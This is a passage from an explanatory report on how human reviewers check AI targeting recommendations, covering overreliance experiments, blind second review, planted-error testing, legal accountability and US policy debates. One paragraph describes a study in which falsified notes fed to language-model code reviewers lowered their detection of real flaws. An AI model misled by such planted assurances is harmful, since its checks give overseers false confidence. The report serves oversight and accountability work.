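*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and two similar measures on a civilian task. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest used one of the three measures, which were meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

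| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports them as a group but does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

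These designs did not improve accuracy overall. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can estimate from the averages that people using these designs were right about 67 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72 percent for people who saw its advice immediately. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, such a design makes sense only where the software is often wrong, or where following bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, as is usually the case in targeting.

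In target vetting, a reviewer could receive the image and the reports without the label and write down what the building seems to be. The officer on the night shift would then have had to open the fourteen-month-old image. At five minutes per target, reviewing all 1,500 targets this way would take 125 hours, but reviewing a random tenth would take 12.5 hours.

Reviewers may also keep their first answer even when the software is right, so a reviewer who disagrees with the software should look for more evidence before choosing between the two answers.

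### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can help a reviewer catch an error if it makes checking easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. They tested this with civilian volunteers, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw a line tracing the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

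In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 cells by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers. A second experiment replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions were hard to follow, and people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation.

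The researchers then made the mistake obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In a fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent. A commander who praises staff only for the number of targets they process gives them little reason to check carefully.

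An airspace display can make an automated decision easier to check by drawing the shell's arc and the helicopter corridor and marking where and when they come closest. An officer may then see at once that the corridor is in the wrong valley.

A target file rarely contains anything as clear as a line through a wall, but an explanation can at least give each report's origin and date. The blue line also required software that could detect its own mistake, and such software could usually have avoided it. A separate program could still flag simple contradictions, such as a school listed in a public business directory at the coordinates of a "naval facility".

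Showing uncertainty takes even less effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. One version of the meal experiment added a line giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and this made no significant difference. A confidence figure can also be badly wrong, as it was for the experimental Air Force targeting program. A specific warning such as "no image for fourteen months" is more useful to a reviewer than "82 percent confident", because the reviewer knows what to do about it.

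Software can also search for the evidence that least fits its recommendation and show that first. In the invented case of the clinic, the officer would see the photograph of the ambulances before the label. This should help with errors of commission, but it will raise some false doubts, since a real headquarters may also have ambulances outside. The software also can't show evidence that nobody collected.

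### A second reviewer who works blind

A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may simply agree. On the Vincennes, the air-defence adviser passed on reports from colleagues he trusted without reading the altitude himself. To avoid this, staff can give the second reviewer the original evidence without the first reviewer's answer or name.

Suppose each reviewer catches 70 percent of errors when working alone, and an error that fools one is no more likely to fool the other. Two reviewers who cannot see each other's decisions will together miss 9 percent. If the second sees the first reviewer's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, the pair will miss 19.5 percent. Errors in a source that both reviewers use still get past both of them, as the earlier calculation showed.

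A blind second review doubles the reviewing time and produces more disputes over valid targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, nearly 10 percent will get at least one rejection, and a third person will have to settle those cases.

The second reviewer could be another program, as in the changes to Maven that let it re-examine the intelligence behind a target. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied AI language models that check computer code for security flaws using another tool's notes, some of which had been made false. False assurances that the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it.

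Changes to the models' instructions did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, but a second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. Although code is very different from satellite imagery, a program that re-checks a target would probably do better if it examined the image before receiving a note saying "confirmed military".

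### More time for the riskier cases

Reviewers who can't examine every target closely can spend more time on those where an error is more likely or would do more harm. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example, who had 6.4 minutes for each of 1,500 targets, could instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 300 riskiest and 3 minutes on each of the rest.

Whether spending more time on the riskiest targets catches more errors depends on how well reviewers sort the targets by risk. Suppose that 30 targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch 30 percent of errors in 3 minutes per target, 50 percent in 6.4 minutes and 90 percent in 20 minutes. If they spend 6.4 minutes on every target, they catch 15 errors. If they instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 300 riskiest targets and 3 minutes on each of the others, they catch about 23, provided that 24 of the 30 errors are among those 300. But if the sorting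 is no better than chance, only 6 errors will be in that group, and reviewers will catch fewer than 13 in total.

Staff should avoid sorting cases for review only by estimated civilian harm, because a wrong record can make the estimate too low. Old imagery, reliance on a single source and a recent change to a corridor are better signs that something may be wrong. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the low-risk cases as thoroughly as the others, to find out what the sorting misses.

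### What happens when time runs out

Reviewers will sometimes run out of time, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens when they do. For a planned strike, the safest default is usually to remove an unchecked target from that day's list. For the shot across the valley, the mission could return to "hold" if nobody has confirmed the helicopter's position within the time limit. Without defaults like these, an approaching deadline gives reviewers a reason to approve.

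Holding fire isn't always safe. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue that a crew with very little time may need a more automated mode to defend itself, while people with more time can weigh the options. They also call for systems that stay safe when they fail, for example by letting a person override them and take manual control.

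An enemy may also learn to exploit a default. If a staff always holds fire when it can't reach a pilot, the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the radio. The staff would then need another way to clear the shot, such as a helicopter corridor agreed in advance.

Commanders should count how often a target comes off the list by default because nobody finished checking it. If this happens to 3 targets in 100, they may decide to accept losing them. If it happens to 40, the staff needs more people or fewer targets.

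### Testing the check with planted errors

A staff can measure how well a check works by planting known errors among the records and counting how many the reviewers catch. A tester might move a corridor two kilometres or relabel a clinic as a headquarters. Someone outside the review team keeps the list of planted errors. The test is safest in an exercise or on a separate copy of the database, because a false target that everyone misses in the live database could be attacked.

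If reviewers miss a fraction *m* of errors of a certain kind, the chance that they catch *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. For a miss rate of 5 percent, the chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent. So if reviewers catch 59 in a row, one can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such errors.

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95 percent confidence | Planted errors to catch in a row |
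|---:|---:|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The test is strict enough that reviewers with a true miss rate of only 2 percent will fail it about 70 percent of the time, by missing at least one of the 59 errors. A commander could allow one miss, but reviewers would then need to catch 92 of 93 errors to support the same conclusion.

The test can also take a long time. If testers plant one error in every 100 records, a staff has to review 5,900 records to encounter 59 errors. That takes about four days at 1,500 records a day, but nearly five months at 40.

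The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. People who catch 59 misplaced corridors may still miss that a base has become a school, and testers can't plant an error that nobody has thought of. The calculation also assumes that each error is an independent trial. If one excellent analyst handles most of them, the result mainly reflects that analyst's skill and may not hold for the night shift.

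Reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual. They may also stay more alert when they find a planted error every hour than they would in real work, where they might go weeks without seeing one. Testers can reduce both effects by planting errors rarely and at irregular times, though the test then takes longer.

The testers have to include correct records too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 59 errors. They should report both the errors that reviewers missed and the correct records that reviewers rejected.

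The National Research Council recommended a simulator in which specialists could study how air traffic controllers respond to rare, unexpected failures. A military staff could use one for failures too dangerous to introduce into working systems, such as a display that freezes while a helicopter crosses the line of fire.

### Building the check in before the system is in use

A staff can't easily add these measures to software that doesn't show its sources or leaves no time for review. CSET and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory both recommend work that has to start earlier.

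In recommendations for CSET based on past accidents, Kahn and colleagues call for standards that users must meet to show that they understand a system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars over misuse of an automated steering feature. It sent out new alerts and controls as a software update, without training, and drivers could easily ignore the accompanying instructions. An analyst who qualified on Maven before its dozens of recent changes may similarly misunderstand what it now checks.

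The second recommendation is that designers keep to a consistent approach and explain any departure from it to existing users. Boeing did not properly tell pilots about new stabilising software on the 737 Max, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The third recommendation, drawn from the contrast between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, is that organisations regularly review their rules against what the system can do and what they want from it. These are sensible lessons from accidents, but case studies can't show how many errors the recommendations would prevent.

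*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, describes a British approach that spreads human involvement across a system's whole life. It draws on four years of work by a NATO research group and warns of "nominal" control, in which a person formally takes part but lacks the time, understanding or power to change the result. The UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, but the paper doesn't represent the ministry's policy.

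They list six things that a person needs in order to control a system:

- a real choice between courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system's state and information
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

The NATO group turned each of these into sample requirements that a buyer can write into a contract. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The buyer has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable. For example, a contract might require that nine out of ten trained officers can finish a target check in the time the system allows. If they need five minutes in testing and the planned schedule gives them two, the buyer knows before any operation that the check will fail.

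People can also keep control at later stages. Before a mission, commanders can limit where and when the system may act and set conditions for aborting. Afterwards, a debrief can examine how people used it. The developers may also have to repeat their tests after they retrain a model, connect it to other systems or deploy it somewhere new. A check that worked with one airspace program may not work once that program also controls the artillery display.

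The group did not fill in the brackets in the sample requirements, so the hardest decisions are still open. Someone has to decide how much time is sufficient and test whether it is.

### One checklist for a shot and a building

A checklist can remind staff to use these measures, but people easily start filling it in from habit. *Recommendations for safer radiotherapy* describes hospital checkers who in effect copy and paste from the last ten checklists they completed, and suggests emphasising the items most important for safety. *Development of a hybrid automated chart checking, data collection, and analysis system* describes a program in another radiotherapy department that shows only the items relevant to the patient's plan. Staff thought it made their checks more consistent and efficient, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a measured catch rate.

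The checklist below therefore has only seven questions, and each requires a fact or a name instead of a tick. The answers continue the two invented cases, with the helicopter 9 kilometres from the shell's path.

| Question | Shot across the valley | Two-storey building |
|---|---|---|
| When did someone last observe the key fact? | 90 seconds ago, against a limit of 55 | Fourteen months ago, against a limit of six |
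| Which separate source confirms it? | The pilot, by radio | None yet, so the staff request a new image and search public maps |
| What did the reviewer think before seeing the software's answer? | The shell should peak at about 1.6 kilometres | Probably a clinic |
| What evidence counts against the software's answer? | A drone team has said it is launching early | A photograph shows ambulances outside |
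| Who repeated the check without seeing the first answer? | A second soldier, who recalculated the arc | An analyst from another team, who saw only the images |
| What makes this case riskier than usual? | The helicopter's route changed an hour ago | All the reports came from one database entry |
| What happens if nobody finishes in time? | The guns hold fire | The target comes off tonight's list |

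The battery can probably fire within a minute or two, once the pilot agrees to stay south of the river and the drone team agrees to wait. The building fails at the first question and should not go back on the list before the new image arrives, whatever confidence level the screen shows.

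## Who answers when the check fails?

The people who plan and approve an attack are responsible for it, and so is their state, even if software recommended the target. But an officer who honestly mistakes a clinic for a headquarters has usually committed no war crime, so a failed check is more likely to end in an internal inquiry than a trial. To judge the officer fairly, investigators need to know what was on the screen at the time.

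Suppose that in the first invented case, the night-shift officer approved the two-storey building, aircraft bombed it, and it was a clinic. In the second, suppose another officer cleared the shot across the valley using a helicopter position that was 90 seconds old, and the shell hit the helicopter.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. So the duty falls on planners as well as the commander who approves the attack, and it continues after approval.

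When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. A UN protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions in the same way. Under this definition, a drone crew watching a launcher that may leave in ten minutes doesn't have to wait for a satellite image, but staff planning to strike a building next week probably have to wait for one if a satellite can take it.

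It is less clear whether a check counts as infeasible when the commander's own choices made it so. Twenty reviewers with 1,500 targets can't spend half an hour on each in one shift, but the commander decided how many targets to assign them. If an attack can wait, it seems more reasonable to drop the targets that nobody has verified, since otherwise a commander could weaken the duty to verify by lengthening the list. A commander might reply that an opening attack loses its surprise if the staff spread it over several weeks, and military considerations do count in judging what is feasible.

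The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 57 doesn't bind the country as treaty law. It does accept a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023, the Pentagon also revised its *Law of War Manual* to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I protects civilians, so it doesn't cover the crew of a friendly army helicopter. An officer who cleared artillery fire that hit the helicopter would answer under the army's own orders and military criminal law, for example for dereliction of duty. If the shell had hit a civilian relief flight, the duty to take precautions for civilians would also apply, even if the officer had made the same mistake, such as skipping a radio call.

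### Why an honest mistake is rarely a crime

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to direct the attack at them. A mistake of fact rules out guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The United States isn't a party to this treaty either, but its military law also treats an honest mistake as a defence to many charges. The night-shift officer believed the clinic was a headquarters and so did not intend to attack a clinic.

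Legal experts told a House of Lords inquiry that an attack may be lawful despite a disastrous result if the commander weighed the expected harm to civilians in good faith, using the information available at the time (Army Technology, *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage*).

But good faith doesn't protect someone who refuses to look. Gary Corn, the former military legal adviser, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was "reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence" and on any AI output. An officer who ignores a warning about old imagery is in a much weaker position than one who never received it. Some international judges have gone further and accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

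In 2015, a US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz killed at least 42 people. US investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this was not a war crime because they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges.

When a check fails, people often say the commander is responsible, but command responsibility has two meanings. In everyday military use, commanders answer for whatever their units do and can lose their jobs over it. In international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

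Criminal command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the night-shift officer made an honest mistake, there is normally no such crime. The commander may still be at fault for their own decision, such as telling the staff to skip target vetting. The state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no one is convicted.

### Directive 3000.09 and target lists

The main American policy on human judgement in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, and the relevant staff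 must be able to audit the data sources.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some are exempt from this approval, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks. An operator might exercise an "appropriate" level of judgement before launch and none afterwards, so *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) overstates the directive when it describes it as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements.

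The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. Maven appears to fall outside it because it recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, even though the directive covers the missiles that hit those targets. Software that only marks airspace as clear also appears to be excluded.

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to its AI capabilities in general. They require staff to remain responsible for using AI and to have auditable methods and data sources, but they don't set a maximum age for an image or a minimum time for a review.

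Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 directive was still in effect, and no revision seems to have replaced it since. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability, and noted that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy. The directive is also easier to change than a law because, as Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), pointed out, the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without asking Congress.

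### What the Anthropic dispute left open

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disagreed over whether a supplier could insist on human control. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, and it sued.

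In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) write that Pentagon officials argued from military necessity, and they think the Pentagon was treating accountability as an operational burden. Hegseth says publicly that the military follows the law and that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

The dispute was about weapons that attack without human approval. It didn't settle what a person must see or do before approving a target that software has recommended. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that drawing the line at fully autonomous weapons suggests that human authorisation is the main safeguard. In the clinic case, a human authorised the attack, so it would have complied with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and matched Hegseth's description of the Pentagon's practice.

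An investigator would have to ask the same questions about the officer's check even if the Pentagon changed suppliers. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon contracted with OpenAI after the dispute, and that the Pentagon's AI chief has sworn in court papers that a version of xAI's Grok contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. The investigator would therefore also need to know which model was in use.

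### Is a signature enough?

The Pentagon holds that existing law already covers AI. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". There is a good case for this view. Commanders have always relied on maps, informants and staff work that they couldn't fully check, and the law has never let them shift responsibility to those sources. A special rule for AI might also make people less careful with records that humans compiled, like the one behind the Minab strike.

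On this view, the night-shift officer can't blame the high confidence score. Relying on the entry was probably unreasonable, because the fourteen-month-old image was in the file, nothing forced an immediate strike, and the officer could have asked for a new image. Much the same is true of the officer who cleared the shot if the display showed that the helicopter's position was 90 seconds old and the pilot was within radio range.

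But if the connection had failed and the display had kept showing the old position as current, the officer might have acted reasonably, and investigators should look at whoever designed or accepted that display. The law can handle this case too, but it gives much less guidance on whether the officer had enough time and information to do the job.

Villar thinks the central problem is lack of information. Whether a person or building is a lawful target can depend on what is happening at that moment. For example, civilians who take part in the fighting lose their protection only while they do so. She argues that software which turns data points into a finished target profile strips out this context, so the officer authorises something they can't properly assess. She thinks software that just displays what analysts have gathered doesn't raise this problem, because people can still work out for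 themselves which targets are lawful.

Klasing and Mysyshyn, two witnesses at the September 2026 hearing that Oliverio covered, also argued that approval isn't real control unless the person approving has enough time and information. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person can become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations.

Villar's argument fits the clinic case fairly well, since the officer saw "headquarters" and a score. But it goes too far if it means such software always prevents a proper assessment. The image was in the file, and an officer who opened it might have recognised a clinic. The officer has real control only if the software gives access to its sources and the commander allows time to read them.

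The argument applies less well to the helicopter case, because clearing that shot took little legal judgement. The officer needed a more recent position, which a ten-second radio call would have provided.

### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think that in some cases no one is responsible. In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it operates, so it may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

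Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't predict the action, or the commander, who couldn't control it, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

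A common argument for holding the commander responsible is that they chose to use a weapon that might behave unpredictably. Gunners can't predict exactly where a shell will land either, but they answer for firing it near a hospital. This argument is convincing when the commander knows roughly how often the weapon goes wrong, but weaker when nobody has measured that or when the weapon fails in a way that testing gave no reason to expect.

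Neither invented case has a gap of this kind, because in both, a person who could have checked the software's output made a decision before the attack. A gap is more likely when software leaves something out. If a learning system filtered out the only report that mentioned a clinic, and nobody could have expected it to, it would be hard to blame the officer for missing the report.

The more common difficulty is that too many people share the responsibility. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it less clear who is responsible for the outcome. In the clinic case, one analyst may have failed to update the record, a designer may have put the image's date on a separate page, and a commander may have set a target of 300 approvals a night. Each can truthfully say that the strike would not have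 happened without the others' mistakes. All of them are therefore partly responsible, though perhaps none did enough to justify a serious punishment.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, and so protect the system and its makers, even when the operator had little control. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

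The night-shift officer could easily end up in this position. The log has the officer's name next to the approval, but other people made the decisions about the display, the old database and the number of reviewers, years earlier or in other offices. The officer who cleared the shot is in the same position if the network connection often dropped and everyone had learned to work around it.

In April 1994, deconfliction failed over northern Iraq when two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed to identify them as friendly, and controllers aboard a radar aircraft who had been tracking the helicopters gave no warning. The Air Force court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised those controllers, and the jury acquitted him in 1995.

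Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea. If a standing rule required a call to the pilot, the radio worked and the officer didn't bother, the officer deserves much of the blame. Investigators can test whether the fault is individual by asking what others did in the same job. If the other nine officers on that shift also approved targets without opening the images, punishing the tenth for the clinic would leave the practice in place.

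### What investigators need

To decide between these explanations, investigators have to reconstruct what the officer could have known. Targeting software can keep a record, as Aegis did on the Vincennes, but that record has to include what the officer's screen showed at the time. If a clerk corrects the database the next morning, the entry will show a clinic that wasn't on the officer's screen.

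| What to record | What it could show about the clinic | What it could show about the shot |
|---|---|---|
| The data on the screen | Whether the image's date was visible | Whether a lost connection was visible |
| The age of the data | The image was fourteen months old | The position was 90 seconds old |
| The recommendation and the software version | Whether the software gave a warning | Whether it used the right shell and corridor |
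| The time spent and the files opened | Whether the officer opened the image | Whether there was time to call the pilot |
| Any dissent | An analyst had reported that the militia left | A soldier had asked for a new position |
| The workload | How many targets were waiting | How many fire missions were waiting |

The length of time an entry was open is easy to misread. If it was open for six minutes, the officer may have studied it or left the desk. A list of the files the officer opened is better evidence, though it can't show whether the officer understood them.

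The record should have a separate place for dissent, linked to the target. At Minab, an investigator who saw only the final approvals would not have known about the analyst's 2019 note.

People may stop writing down doubts if they expect investigators to use those notes against colleagues. US military aviation deals with this by holding separate safety and legal investigations after serious accidents. Witnesses in the safety investigation can receive a promise that the military won't use their statements to discipline anyone. Targeting staffs could also separate the two investigations, although families of the dead may reasonably object to an inquiry whose evidence they can't see.

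Investigations also require staff. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran. If 1 percent led to a credible report of civilian harm, there would be 170 cases to investigate. If each case took two weeks, one investigator would need about six and a half years, and ten would need about eight months.

The Pentagon's programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm is supposed to support this work. According to Just Security, the programme's policies remain intact on paper, but its resources have fallen drastically since early 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general issued findings on the programme in May 2026.

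### What Congress has asked for

Soon after the Minab strike, 46 Senate Democrats asked the Pentagon to explain it, and days later House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). They would learn little from a plain yes, and more by asking what evidence each reviewer looked at and how old it was.

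Members of Congress have since proposed several laws. In July 2026, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would require meaningful human oversight of intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defence would be exempt.

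The rule requiring a second, "non-AI" source comes close to requiring an independent check, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. People entered the mistaken record for the Minab school by hand, so a commander might have satisfied the rule by pointing to that record. The bill would do more to prevent such errors if it required a source that didn't draw on the same database and set a limit on the source's age.

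The annual defence bill could close the gap in Directive 3000.09. The House version would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which would clearly include Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate version would require commanders or operators to be able to stop a system's use of force and to understand the context in which it operates. It would also set up a repository of failures.

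Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a named, accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Just Security points out that the bills give little guidance on what information staff must keep to reconstruct a decision. A list of approvals might comply even if it omitted the age of the images used.

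None of this was law by late 2026. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiations on a final version were under way. Even a law might not be enough, since the administration has claimed that Congress cannot limit some of its powers. Congress would then have to rely on its control of the budget and its own inquiries.

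### Talks between governments

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Villar reports that the expert group there describes these weapons much as the Pentagon does, so software that recommends a target to an officer falls outside the description. The governments also haven't agreed on what human involvement to require. Some want it to be "appropriate" or "sufficient", while others want stricter "meaningful" human control.

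Governments also discuss military AI more broadly at the UN General Assembly and at a series of summits on its responsible use. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision-support systems: include them in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They recommend that governments consider whether a separate process is needed and apply lessons about human oversight from the weapons talks to any new effort.

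Governments could avoid setting up a new forum by discussing target-recommending software in the Geneva talks, but they already disagree there about weapons that need no human approval. A separate process could focus on questions such as how old a target record may be, but it would take time to set up, and the states that use these systems most might not join.

Küsters and Conradie argue that Western limits on military AI make strategic sense only if other countries accept limits that outsiders can verify. Human checks are very difficult to verify. An inspector can count missile launchers in a satellite image, but can't tell from outside a headquarters whether an officer opened the latest photograph before approving a strike. The inspector would need the same logs as an investigator, and those logs contain some of a military's most closely guarded intelligence.
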